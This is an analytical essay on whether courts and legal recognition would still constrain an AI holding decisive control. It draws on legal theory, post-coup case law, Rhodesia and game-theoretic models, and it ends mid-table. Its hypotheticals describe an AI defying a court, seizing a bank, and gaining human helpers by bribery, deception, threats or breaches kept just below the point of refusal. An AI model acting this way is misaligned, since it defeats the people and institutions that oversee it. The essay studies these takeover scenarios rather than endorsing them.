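# Does Legal Recognition Still Matter Once an AI Holds Decisive Practical Control?

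## The question and the two positions

Whether legal recognition still matters once an AI holds decisive practical control is a question for both legal theory and AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Some AI safety researchers think that an AI system, or a group of them, could one day control enough weapons, money and machinery that no human institution could take back control. They disagree about what would then happen to courts, property titles and statutes. One position is that law depends on power and would stop mattering. The other is that the AI would still need people to run things for it, and that people look to the law when deciding how to act.

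### A data centre and a bank account

In a hypothetical case, an AI system runs a data centre, which houses the servers such systems operate on, and pays the bills from a bank account. A court rules that the building and the account belong to a company that wants the AI out. The AI does not hand them over. It has changed the passwords, it operates the door locks, and the bank's software still accepts its payment instructions.

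The company has legal recognition, meaning that courts and officials accept that it validly owns the building and the money. The term also covers their acceptance that someone validly contracts or governs. The AI has practical control, the ability to decide what happens to a resource or institution, whatever the legal position. Even without AI, one party often has recognition while another has control, as when a tenant stays on after the lease has ended. The recognized party usually regains control because someone acts on the court's ruling, such as a bailiff who opens the door or a bank that issues new credentials.

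That suggests the AI controls less than its passwords imply. The account is an entry in the bank's books, and the bank's employees can freeze it. Other people operate the grid that supplies its electricity, and technicians have to repair its cooling pumps when they break down. These are the AI's essential helpers, the people whose work a seizure of power depends on. For them, the ruling is a legal signal, a public act that shows people whether an order is lawful. A vote or a signature can also be a legal signal.

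Whether the helpers act on the signal depends partly on legitimacy, the belief among people that someone has the right to be obeyed. Legitimacy and legal recognition can exist without each other. A court can recognise an owner whom every technician considers dishonest, and technicians can keep taking orders from a manager whose appointment was legally void.

In a larger version of the case, the AI also runs the bank, the grid, the armed drones that might have escorted the bailiff, and similar systems across the world. At some point it has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to take and keep control of the world against all opposition. The AI in the data centre has no such advantage, though people would describe both systems as "in control". Much of the disagreement about law comes from confusing these two kinds of control.

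### Three jobs that law might do

It also comes from treating law as one thing. *Superintelligence and Law*, an article forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, separates several roles that AI agents may take on: subjects of law, consumers of law who use contracts and courts, and producers and enforcers who write, interpret and administer it. For the question of control, it is more useful to ask whether the law is supposed to affect the behaviour of the AI itself, of the people whose help it needs, or of other AIs.

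The law can bind the AI itself through sanctions or through the AI's own aims. Sanctions may not work even on today's systems. In *Should AIs be people too?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes legal personhood for AI, Brakel (2026) says nobody knows whether taking money from an AI system does what a fine does to a person, or whether the threat of being switched off deters it as prison deters people. If an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, sanctions fail because nobody can carry them out. Obedience that comes from the AI's own aims does not depend on force. If developers managed to build a system that wanted to comply with the law, it would give up the data centre even though no one could make it. *Superintelligence and Law* expects new difficulties in building such a system, because the same agents would be using and helping to shape the human law that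 was meant to guide them.

Guiding helpers requires much less of the AI. Even if the AI is wholly indifferent to the court, it can lose access to the account because the ruling changes what a bank employee does. The law can have this effect as long as the AI depends on people and some of them follow the ruling.

AIs may also want law for their dealings with each other. If several systems share the world and none can defeat the others without heavy losses, they may want a settled record of who holds which machines and a way to enforce promises, for much the same reasons that companies do. *Superintelligence and Law* describes a similar case, in which agents use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with other actors, human or not. A group of AIs might keep existing property law because it is already in place and widely known, or they might write their own law and leave people out of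 it.

So "law is irrelevant" can be true of one function of law and false of another. In the data centre, law may fail completely to bind the AI and still determine the outcome through its effect on the bank and the utility. In a world of several self-sufficient AIs, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra defines as AI systems and machines that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human disappeared, law would have no helpers left to guide, yet the systems might go to great lengths to honour contracts with one another. A single all-powerful AI that cared about legality would obey rules that nobody could enforce and that no other AI was there to rely on. Anyone who claims that law would or would not matter needs to specify which of these situations they mean.

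### Recognition the AI wants, and recognition that stands in its way

Some legal recognition would belong to the AI, such as its own title to the data centre or an office that made its orders lawful. Other recognition gives humans rights against the AI, such as the company's title in the example or an elected government's exclusive right to command the army.

An AI might care a great deal about voiding other people's legal claims and hardly at all about gaining its own. If the servers are running and the bills are paid, holding title in its own name may add little, while the company's title still gives the bank a reason to freeze the account. But an AI that wants soldiers to follow its orders would benefit from a valid appointment in a way that it would not from voiding someone else's.

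What the AI could obtain for itself depends on the kind of legal status. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish two kinds of legal person. Fictional persons, such as companies, exist because law constitutes them, and a legal body can create or end them. Natural persons, such as human beings, exist independently of law, which recognises them on the basis of facts about their nature. A company-style status would therefore be worth only as much as the legal order that granted it, and the survival of that order is in doubt. Brakel instead distinguishes a "thin" personhood, which covers owning property, contracting and suing, from a "thick" one that adds political rights such as the vote. Thin personhood would be enough for the data centre but not for governing.

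Humans can bring claims against the AI even if it has no legal status. Courts have long had a procedure for actions against things, called *in rem*, which Alexander and colleagues illustrate with *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). The procedure let the court decide who was entitled to the casks when the owner was absent or unknown, without making the casks persons, and its decision bound everyone with an interest in them. A court could deal with a building full of servers in much the same way, if someone were able and willing to carry out its order.

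Much of the public argument about AI personhood concerns the period before an AI holds decisive control. Brakel quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning about "corporations without humans" that lobby politicians and sue people in court. The fear is that an AI could use legal rights to gather power. Someone can share that fear and still think the rights would be worthless to the AI, and to everybody else, once it had gathered enough power. By contrast, the argument for giving AIs property rights is that a system with something to lose under the existing rules has a reason to bargain for what it wants rather than seize it.

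### The two positions

On the first view, law follows power. A court cannot overcome an armed opponent by itself, and a title deed protects its holder only as far as other people will defend it. Once an AI controls the weapons, money and machines that matter, nobody can enforce the ruling about the data centre. Legal theorists would say that the rules had lost their efficacy, meaning that people no longer generally obeyed them. The adverse ruling would not stand for long either. Judges and registrars have to live under whoever is in charge, and once power has clearly changed hands they have every reason to make the new arrangement official. Recognition therefore arrives late and records an outcome it did nothing to bring about. The AI would not need real legitimacy to get people's help, because a system able to get this far could pay, deceive or threaten them, or forge the signatures they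 look for, while replacing them with machines.

On the second view, controlling a bank or an army means having a large number of people carry out instructions day after day, and any of them might stop. A payment clerk who refuses alone loses a job or worse, but if everyone in the building refuses together, the whole enterprise may halt. Game theorists call this a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. People in a coordination game look for a focal point, the option they converge on because each expects the others to choose it. A supreme court's ruling serves well because it is public and everyone knows that the others have seen it. A court with no force of its own can therefore influence the people who have it. Even an AI with no respect for law would then have good reason to seek lawful-looking authority and to fear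 a ruling against it. On this view, calling an AI's control "decisive" while it still relies on human staff assumes that the staff will keep working, which is the point in dispute.

Both sides can agree that law would have no function if an AI were self-sufficient, faced no rivals and did not care about legality. Their disagreement about less extreme cases is largely factual. It concerns how long an AI could hold great power while still needing people, and how those people would behave in the meantime.

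### The law as it stands

Under present law, the AI in the example could not own the data centre in its own name. Most legal systems distinguish subjects, who hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Alexander and colleagues report that AI systems count as objects in every jurisdiction that has ruled on their status. When an object causes harm, courts normally hold a subject responsible, such as the manufacturer or owner.

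Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should. Recognition as a person, he writes, "remains in the gift of the state". He also points out that software does not need personhood to take part in commerce. Electronic agents already conclude trades and contracts, and American rules such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act validate the results by attributing them to the person or company behind the software. An AI can therefore do a great deal of business without being a legal person, as long as its actions can be attributed to a human or company. For superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognition in every domain, Chesterman allows that the question may become whether AIs will recognise us.

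Argentina has come closest to granting AI legal recognition. President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill for what Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, describes as a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. It could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, companies that operate this way without employees would have to include the word "Automated" in their names.

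Stanciuc reports that even the most autonomous format needed a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, plus a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports instead that the original text required no responsible human and that the government backed down in August. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, then announced that a person or a legal entity would have to answer for each automated company. The two reports may be describing different posts, since a person can sign for a company without sitting on the body that runs it. Either way, the AI in the example could have held its data centre through such a company, and a court would have had somebody to address an order to. The measure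 was still a bill on 27 September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' criticism of it.

American states have been moving in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) in The Regulatory Review. Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to a summary by the bill tracker FastDemocracy, its act excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" throughout the state code.

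Other proposals have not got as far. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* lists no step after the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on 21 April. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. It would also deny them legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*. The bill had not left its House committee by March. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator proposed a law in September to prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability.

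Many of these sponsors are concerned about liability rather than a seizure of power. Oklahoma's sponsor, quoted in The Regulatory Review, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Public opinion currently favors the sponsors' position. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered American voters said that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

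The wording of the measures matters more here than the motives behind them. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes the Idaho and Utah measures as forbidding government entities to recognise an AI as a legal person. They bind registrars, judges and agencies, not the AI. If an AI with great practical power presented a deed for registration in Boise, Idaho's statute would give the clerk a lawful ground to refuse it but would not otherwise affect what happened next.

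## Legal theory and what courts did after coups

The clerk in Boise could rely on Idaho's statute only while Idaho's statutes were still the law there. If an AI controlled the city, someone would have to decide whether those statutes were still the law. Legal philosophers disagree about what makes a set of rules the law of a place, though most think it depends at least partly on power. They also disagree about whose obedience counts, which matters a great deal if machines do the work of soldiers, clerks and judges.

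### Four accounts of how law rests on power

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the English jurist John Austin argued that laws are a sovereign's commands, and that a command is a wish backed by a threat of harm. In his account, the sovereign is the person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys nobody else. A court's rulings count as law because the sovereign lets them stand. When most of the society comes to habitually obey a new ruler instead, that ruler becomes the source of law.

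Austin defined a sovereign as a "determinate human superior", so an AI could not literally be one. Without the word "human", the theory works much as before. It requires the population at large to obey habitually, and machine police that never desert would probably make that habit easier to maintain. The ruling about the data centre would remain law for as long as the AI tolerated it. But an AI that seized mines and power stations and gave people no orders would have practical control without being a sovereign, because nobody would be obeying it.

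The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought that Austin had confused law with force. For Kelsen, a legal order consists of norms, which prescribe how people ought to behave, and each norm draws its validity from a higher one. A parking fine rests on a by-law, the by-law on a statute, and the statute on the constitution. Above the constitution, lawyers presuppose a basic norm, or *Grundnorm*, that people ought to behave as the constitution prescribes. They have no reason to presuppose such a norm for a constitution that everyone has stopped following, so efficacy is a condition of validity, though not the same thing as validity. *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason* (Mahmud 1994), a survey of court rulings after coups, quotes Kelsen's test of efficacy, which is that people must "by and large" obey the norms, or officials must apply them to those who disobey. On Kelsen's view, revolutionaries whose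 rules meet this test have made valid law, and those who fail have committed treason.

This measure does not require the officials to be human. If machines applied an AI's rules and people complied out of fear, the order would be valid. But Kelsen's test concerns the legal order as a whole. If an AI ignored every ruling against it while millions of people went on paying rent, registering marriages and obeying the police, the existing law would have failed against one very powerful offender. It would still be by and large effective, and so still valid.

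H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), objected to Austin that a gunman can force a bank clerk to hand over money without giving the clerk a duty to do so. Hart argued that a legal system also needs a "rule of recognition", a shared practice among officials for identifying which rules count as law. Ordinary people need only obey, for whatever reason, but officials must accept the rule of recognition as a common standard and criticise colleagues who depart from it. Hart allowed that in an extreme case only officials might accept the rule, while everyone else obeyed without question, perhaps to their own destruction.

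Whether a machine can "accept" a rule depends on what acceptance requires. Software could do it well if acceptance only means applying the rule consistently and treating departures as errors to correct, but the answer is unclear if acceptance requires an attitude. Human officials take years to settle on a common standard, and they can split, whereas whoever controls the training of machine officials could give a million copies the same standard in one update. Copies that treated court rulings as binding might enforce the data centre judgment against a very powerful AI. If that AI gained control of the next update, they would enforce its decrees instead.

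In his essay "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), David Hume asked how the few can rule the many when the many are stronger. He concluded that "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion." He thought this was true even of tyrants. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards by their opinion. Hume used "opinion" to cover both belief in a government's legitimacy and the belief that it serves people's interests.

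Machine officials weaken Hume's argument more than they weaken the other arguments, because Hume's assumes that rulers need humans to use force for them. An emperor whose guards had no opinions could treat everyone as he treated his unarmed subjects. People who ran mines, ports and chip factories could still stop work, but this would give them power only while the AI needed their supplies. Hume's argument would apply again if the guards were separate AI systems with their own aims. The ruling AI would then have to persuade them, and human opinion would matter only if those systems cared about it.

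An AI could therefore rule by law without one willing human official on Kelsen's account, on Austin's if the word "human" is dropped from it, and on Hart's if "accept" is read loosely. None of the three thought that a regime's legality made it just. The second position, that people's beliefs can check a ruler who holds the weapons, depends on Hume's argument, so automation could weaken it more than the other positions.

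### Rulings on regimes still in power

Judges have had to rule on the legality of coups while the people who staged them held power. Mahmud reviews the cases he could find from former British colonies and territories and reports that, with one exception, courts validated every usurping regime that was still in office.

Pakistan's Supreme Court set the model for the other decisions. On 7 October 1958 President Iskandar Mirza abrogated the constitution, dissolved the assemblies and put the army commander, General Ayub Khan, in charge of martial law. Twenty days later the court decided *State v. Dosso*, a group of criminal appeals that depended on rights in the abolished constitution. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir used Kelsen's theory as his test. Under it, the leaders of a failed revolution are traitors, but if they can make the inhabitants conform, the revolution becomes a source of law, however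 sordid their motives. The court held that the coup had succeeded and that the rights had disappeared with the constitution. Mahmud points out that it cited no evidence that the new order was effective. Ayub Khan forced Mirza out the day after the decision.

Uganda's High Court followed *Dosso* in *Uganda v. Matovu*. In February 1966 Prime Minister Milton Obote, backed by the army, had assumed full powers and thrown out the constitution, and in April a hastily recalled assembly approved a new one. Michael Matovu, a county chief detained by the government, argued that the old constitution still protected him. The judges rejected the government's claim that they had no power to examine the question, but ruled in its favour because the change was abrupt, fell outside the old constitution, replaced the legal order and produced an effective government. They relied on unchallenged affidavits from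 officials and on recognition by the foreign states with which Uganda dealt. An AI that controlled the ministries could supply similar affidavits.

The High Court of South Africa's *Mangope v. Van Der Walt and Another* (1994) concerned an outside takeover of Bophuthatswana, a territory that South Africa had declared independent under apartheid. In March 1994 strikes and looting broke out there, largely because its president, Lucas Mangope, had refused to rejoin South Africa in time for the coming elections. His government asked for South African troops, who restored order. On 12 March South Africa's foreign minister told Mangope that he could not continue as head of government. Two administrators replaced him, suspended much of the constitution and left the courts alone.

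Judge Comrie ruled 37 days after the takeover. He agreed that it had breached Bophuthatswana's constitution and sovereignty. He then asked whether the new administration was firmly established, with no rival government, and whether most people were complying with it. The administrators had an army behind them, and Mangope was no longer asking for his office back. Comrie recognised them as lawful, adding that an annulment would be "of little practical assistance to the community" if they were fully in control. After South African troops put down an earlier coup against Mangope in 1988, a court in the same territory had allowed the coup's leader and 194 others to be tried for treason.

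### Rulings on regimes that had fallen

Pakistan's Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* in *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab*, decided on 20 April 1972. It held that General Yahya Khan had usurped power illegally when he took over from Ayub in March 1969, proclaimed martial law and abrogated another constitution. The judges said that obedience had to become habitual before it could make a new order valid, and that *Dosso* had validated a regime whose leader was ousted within a day. They still upheld many of Yahya's measures, including completed transactions and whatever the ordinary running of the state had required. By then the court had little to fear from Yahya, who had lost a civil war and half the country and had handed over power four months earlier. Justice Yaqub Ali wrote that a usurper might silence the courts for a while, but should stand trial for treason as soon as he lost the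 means of coercion.

In Grenada, a left-wing movement led by Maurice Bishop seized power in March 1979, set up its own courts and governed until October 1983, when a faction killed Bishop and American troops invaded. Nineteen people then faced murder charges in a court that the revolution had created, and argued that the court was illegal. In *Mitchell v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, the president of the Court of Appeal, Haynes, accepted that a revolutionary government could become lawful, but only if it was firmly established, people obeyed it, they did so out of support rather than fear, and it did not appear oppressive and undemocratic. He found the first two conditions met but the evidence of popular support too weak, so he declined to hold that Bishop's government had been lawful. The Court of Appeal still upheld the trial court on grounds of necessity, because Grenada had no other.

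Peftinas (2025), in *Unconstitutional Legality*, distinguishes a doctrine of "successful" revolution, as in *Dosso*, from one of "acclaimed" revolution, which also requires popular acceptance. An AI that frightened people into compliance could satisfy the *Dosso* test but would fail Haynes's. Comrie rejected Haynes's conditions in 1994, partly because popular support is hard to test. Testing it would be even harder with an AI skilled at persuasion, because a court would have to decide whether support the AI had manufactured counted.

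### Rhodesia, 1965 to 1979

Rhodesia is the most useful of these cases because legal recognition and practical control were separate there for fourteen years. It was a largely self-governing British colony run by its white minority. On 11 November 1965, Prime Minister Ian Smith's government declared independence and issued a new constitution without the old one's provision for eventual majority rule. The British governor dismissed Smith and his ministers, and within a week Britain's Parliament took back the colony's law-making powers, but Smith kept control of the civil service and the army.

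The governor, wanting to preserve order, also told public servants and judges to carry on with their normal work but not to assist the rebellion. This let them regard the regime as illegal while still running its offices, courts and prisons. A legal signal aimed at essential helpers can therefore fail even when they hear it and respect its source.

The case of Daniel Madzimbamuto, a detained political activist, tested the regime's legality after it extended his detention under the new constitution. Two High Court judges held in 1966 that neither the constitution nor the government was lawful. They still enforced the government's measures, one on grounds of necessity and the other on grounds of public policy. Justice Goldin wrote that it would be "completely unrealistic" to assume that a court decision could alter the situation.

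On appeal in January 1968, five judges divided three ways. Two thought that effective control had made the regime lawful within Rhodesia. Chief Justice Beadle and another judge called it a *de facto* government (one that ruled in fact) and held that it could do whatever its lawful predecessor could have done. Beadle reasoned that full lawfulness required that the regime's control "is" likely to continue, and he found only that it "seems" likely to. Justice Fieldsend held that the regime was neither lawful nor a *de facto* government, because a court could not assist in overthrowing the constitution that had created the court, but he would have upheld some measures needed for everyday order.

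The case then went to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the colony's final court of appeal. Hahlo noted in *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution* that the arguments repeatedly cited names seldom heard outside the lecture room, including Kelsen's. The Privy Council decided *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (reported in 1969) on 23 July 1968. Lord Reid accepted the results in *Dosso* and *Matovu*, where no one was still fighting for the old government. But Britain was still trying to regain Rhodesia. Calling Smith the lawful ruler would have meant that Britain, the legitimate government, was opposing the lawful one by asserting its own rights. The regime was therefore unlawful, and so was the detention.

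The ruling briefly disrupted Rhodesia's courts. The High Court suspended all criminal proceedings while a judge considered what the ruling meant for 32 Africans on trial for terrorism, according to *Rhodesian Judges In A Dilemma* (1968), a report in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper. Later that year, in *R v. Ndhlovu*, Beadle's court declared that the Privy Council no longer bound it and that Smith's government had become fully lawful. Beadle now thought it reasonably certain that British sanctions would not bring the regime down. Ministers had already sworn that they would ignore an adverse ruling, and Beadle had called such a ruling a *brutum fulmen*, a harmless thunderbolt. In March the regime had hanged three men whom the Queen had reprieved. Fieldsend resigned that month and Justice Young in August.

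No state ever formally recognised Rhodesia, and this did real but uneven harm. In December 1965 Britain replaced the board of Rhodesia's central bank with one in London, which took control of the reserves held there. As with the data centre's bank account, Smith kept the building and the staff but lost whatever money depended on a foreign bank's view of who was entitled to give instructions. A year later the United Nations Security Council imposed its first mandatory economic sanctions. Exports fell by roughly a third in 1966. Rhodesian traders had to sell at a discount and buy at a premium through middlemen, and the government could not borrow openly abroad. Non-recognition also affected private life. In 1970 an English court refused to recognise a Rhodesian divorce because the judge who granted it held office under the rebel constitution.

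Yet oil kept arriving through South Africa and Mozambique, and the economy grew quickly until about 1974. The regime fell because of a guerrilla war that killed at least 20,000 people and because it lost foreign support. Portugal left Mozambique in 1975. South Africa held back fuel and ammunition in 1976, and Smith soon accepted majority rule in principle. A new government under a black prime minister, Abel Muzorewa, took office in 1979 but also failed to win recognition. That December, parliament voted to return the country to British rule, fourteen years and one month after the declaration. Zimbabwe became independent in April 1980, with Fieldsend as its first chief justice.

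It is hard to say how much of this was due to non-recognition. Excluding the majority from power would probably have led to war even if every government had recognised Rhodesia. White rule lasted until 1994 in South Africa, which was a recognised state, but South Africa was also far richer and better armed. The safest conclusion is that non-recognition made a vulnerable regime poorer and more dependent on a few suppliers, because Rhodesia relied on buyers, banks and fuel suppliers it did not control. Smith had nothing like a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that had one would be in a stronger position, even if it still needed human suppliers. If it made its own fuel and parts, non-recognition would not harm it in these ways.

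### Whether a ruling ever changed the outcome

Courts did not consistently wait until control was secure. Munir recognized a new government after 20 days and Comrie after 37, while Beadle hesitated for almost three years over a government that ran the whole country throughout. The presence of a rival explains the difference better than the passage of time. Nobody was seriously trying to restore the old order in Pakistan or Bophuthatswana, whereas Britain was applying sanctions to Rhodesia. If judges treated an AI in the same way, a government in exile that still had an army or a few allies might delay the AI's recognition for years.

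Judges condemned usurpers mainly when it was safe. Yahya and Bishop were already out of power, and the Privy Council sat in London, beyond the usurpers' reach. Mahmud quotes the remark that Pakistan's courts had "yet to dismount a leader on horseback". The exception among his cases was Nigeria, where the Supreme Court struck down a decree of the military government in April 1970 and held that the government was not a revolutionary one. Fifteen days later the soldiers issued a new decree, which used Kelsen's vocabulary to declare that their government was revolutionary and that the judgment was void, and the court gave in. In Pakistan, Yaqub Ali had become chief justice by the time another general took power in 1977. The general removed him within two days of the court agreeing to hear a challenge to the coup. In 1981 the same regime demanded a new oath from senior judges, and nineteen lost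 their posts.

Fiji is a counterexample. After a coup in 2000, the military declared the constitution abrogated and installed a civilian interim government. In the *Prasad* case of March 2001, which Peftinas also discusses, Fiji's Court of Appeal held that the constitution was still in force because the interim government had not proved that the people accepted the constitution's replacement. The government had promised to abide by the decision, and it did. Fiji held elections under the old constitution within six months, but the interim leader won and the ousted prime minister did not get his job back.

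Fiji's military commander, Frank Bainimarama, seized power himself in 2006. When the Court of Appeal ruled against his government in April 2009, the president abrogated the constitution the next day and dismissed every judge. The same court had now ruled against two governments in eight years, but those in control were willing to lose only the first time. A ruling can change the result when the people in power are divided, have committed themselves to obey, or need the goodwill of others who care about the ruling. The Nigerian soldiers and Bainimarama faced no such pressure, or not enough to make them obey.

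Even regimes that could dismiss judges tried to win their approval. Smith's government let judges refuse a new oath and then examine whether the government was legal. One of those judges, Macdonald, said that only uncertainty about the High Court's attitude had cast doubt on the government's status. Mahmud thinks that usurpers want this approval because people respect judges, and that courts may sometimes get concessions in return. But the concessions in his cases were modest and tended to end once judges used them to obstruct the regime.

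The sample is also biased, because it contains only usurpers who left the courts open and allowed a case to reach judgment. All of them needed human judges to handle ordinary thefts and debts. An AI with software that could do this work would have less reason to tolerate a judge like Fieldsend.

### The complaint that judges misused Kelsen

Many legal scholars deny that the judges in these cases discovered that law follows effective power. If they had, the cases would be strong evidence for the first position. Kelsen was describing how a legal theorist, looking on from outside, can tell which legal order is valid, not advising judges how to rule. He wrote in 1965 that he had never held "the foolish opinion" that his theory binds a judge as legal norms do. In *Jilani*, the court made the same criticism of *Dosso*.

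The mistake matters because judges are among the officials whose conduct makes an order effective. A theorist can wait to see whether courts, police and taxpayers go along with a coup, but a judge who decides whether to go along with it by asking whether it is effective helps determine the answer. The legal scholar R. W. M. Dias wrote of the Rhodesian judges that they "kept cementing effectiveness" until they could treat their own work as an objective fact. On this reading, Beadle's prediction that the regime would last also helped it last.

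J. W. Harris defended the judges, arguing that they acted properly as legal scientists because they had strong evidence that the revolutions would succeed whatever they decided. Lesotho's chief justice, who upheld a military government in 1988, said that to deny Kelsen's theory was to turn one's back on history. Kelsen had contributed to some of the confusion by writing that, according to normative jurisprudence, courts "ought to decide" what sociologists predict they will. Mahmud accepts that courts misread Kelsen but also faults the theory for treating every coup as the destruction of the whole legal order, when most usurpers replace the people at the top and leave the law of contract and theft unchanged.

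Harris's defence depends on the factual claim that the ruling would have made no difference. That is plausible for Bophuthatswana, where an outside army had already decided the outcome. It is less certain for Pakistan in October 1958, when the regime was three weeks old and its two leaders were about to fall out. Early on, officials are still watching what other officials do, and a judgment can help them coordinate.

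Besides approving or defying a usurper, judges could resign, as Fieldsend and Young did, although that left vacancies for the regime to fill. Mahmud would prefer courts to declare the legitimacy and validity of a coup a political question outside their competence, and to keep reviewing what the regime does to individuals. Judges facing an AI could likewise keep the ordinary courts open without certifying the new ruler. Withholding certification might make some human officials and soldiers hesitate, but it would affect machines in those posts only if someone had built them to check for it.

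## A model of legal signals and human helpers

A court's ruling may make a clerk or soldier hesitate, depending partly on what they expect everyone else to do. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this for merchants, citizens and police officers, not for AI. The models show how a ruling can change the outcome even when the court has no force behind it. They also show which of the conditions necessary for this an AI could remove.

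### Punishment without a police force

Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2012) starts with a market that has no police and no court able to collect a fine. Two buyers purchase goods from the same seller in every period and pay in advance. The seller can sometimes save money by delivering late or not at all. The buyers cannot get their money back, but they can refuse to buy in the next period.

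Suppose each sale brings in 100 and an honest delivery costs 60, so the seller earns 40. Cheating one buyer saves 60. If only that buyer stays away for a period, the seller loses 40 and still gains by cheating. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses 80 and would have done better to deliver. Hadfield and Weingast confine their model to cases like this, where it takes a boycott by both buyers to deter cheating. In their notation, the cost of delivery *c* lies between δ*P*/(1 + δ) and 2δ*P*/(1 + 2δ), where *P* is the price and δ is the weight people give to the next period's payoffs relative to this one's.

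The buyers therefore have to boycott together, which means agreeing on which deliveries were wrongful. Each has a private view that the other cannot reconstruct. One may count ten days as late while the other counts it as normal. They need what Hadfield and Weingast call a "common logic", a public system for classifying conduct as wrongful or not. An outside institution, such as a merchants' guild, village elders or a supreme court, does the classifying but leaves the punishment to the buyers.

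In the model, a buyer has a reason to give up a period's trade over a wrong done to someone else, because joining the boycott shows the other buyer that the shared rules are still worth upholding. If one buyer fails to join, the other concludes that the rules have lost their support and stops boycotting too, after which the seller can cheat both. *The logic of commitment*, a book chapter on the rule of law, makes a similar argument about citizens. If they abandon the law whenever it is inconvenient, they can no longer rely on each other to enforce it when they need it. The buyer who starts the boycott loses two periods of trade and the one who follows loses one, so the first buyer needs rules that fit their own interests more closely than the second buyer does.

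Several familiar features of law follow from this. Rules must be stable, because buyers accept a loss now in return for protection later. Rules must also be public and clear. If buyers might read a rule differently, it is unclear whether one who skips a boycott has given up on the rules or only disagrees about this case. Hadfield and Weingast think this helps explain why legal systems usually have a single highest court.

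The rules must also be general, but only enough to serve everyone whose help is needed for punishment. If two elite buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the model does not require the law to protect a third buyer who is a peasant.

In a companion paper, *Law without the State* (2012), Hadfield and Weingast use the model to reinterpret medieval Iceland, California during the gold rush and the trading networks of medieval merchants, where legal order existed without a central enforcer. These cases make the mechanism plausible in fairly small communities. In larger ones, people may leave punishment to others, and Hadfield and Weingast suggest this may be a key reason states took over enforcement.

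### Rulers and their staff

A ruler who breaks the law is in roughly the position of the dishonest seller. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler may be able to defeat any one group of citizens but not all of them at once. To resist together, they first have to agree on what counts as a breach, which is difficult because their situations differ. People whom the ruler favours may see an emergency decree as overdue, while its targets see it as tyranny. A constitution can help by defining breaches in advance. In Weingast's account, limits on a government last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials do better by respecting them.

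Mass resistance is hard to organise, but Dragu and Polborn (2013) show in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that a ruler's own staff can impose limits even when the public does nothing. In their model, a ruler issues an order and administrators, such as police officers and soldiers, choose how much effort to put into it. Those who carry out an illegal order risk punishment only if the ruler later loses power. The risk is real but uncertain. Greece prosecuted members of its security forces within two years of its return to democracy in 1974, while courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than twenty years after their dictatorships ended.

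The administrators' effort also helps to keep the ruler in power. If all of them work hard, the ruler will probably survive and nobody will face trial. If all of them hold back, the ruler may fall, which makes holding back the safer choice. In Dragu and Polborn's numerical example, administrators put an effort of 2 into a legal order and either 1.876 or 0.592 into an illegal one, depending on what they expect of one another. The ruler would move policy by up to 0.124 units to stay within the law and avoid the smaller drop in effort, and by up to 1.408 units to avoid the larger one. Over nine-tenths of the larger shift therefore comes from the administrators' expectations about each other. Dragu and Polborn chose the numbers to show that coordination can matter more than the fear of punishment alone, not to estimate how much it matters in any real government.

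In a variation of the model, the administrators tolerate small breaches of the legal limit and reduce their effort only when the ruler goes further. The legal limit is 1.8, the ruler's ideal policy is 3, and effort collapses beyond 2, so the ruler chooses 2. The effective limit is the point at which administrators expect each other to stop cooperating. An AI that kept every breach just below that point might never provoke a refusal.

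All of this depends on rulers eventually losing power, which happens through deaths, coups and revolutions. An AI does not grow old, and one with a decisive strategic advantage could by definition defeat a coup. If its staff were certain it would stay in power, they would expect no punishment, and the legal limit would not affect their effort. But if they wrongly believed it might lose power, the limit could still restrain the AI.

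### One clerk's decision

A simpler example shows how a ruling could change what one person does. A payment clerk works for an AI that has seized control of a bank. The clerk doesn't know whether the AI's control will last, and must decide whether to process its payments. The payoffs below and all other numbers in this example are illustrative.

| The clerk's choice | The AI's control holds | The AI's control fails |
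|---|---|---|
| Obey | +2 (keeps the job and gains favour) | −8 (faces prosecution) |
| Refuse | −6 (faces dismissal or worse) | 0 (faces no penalty) |

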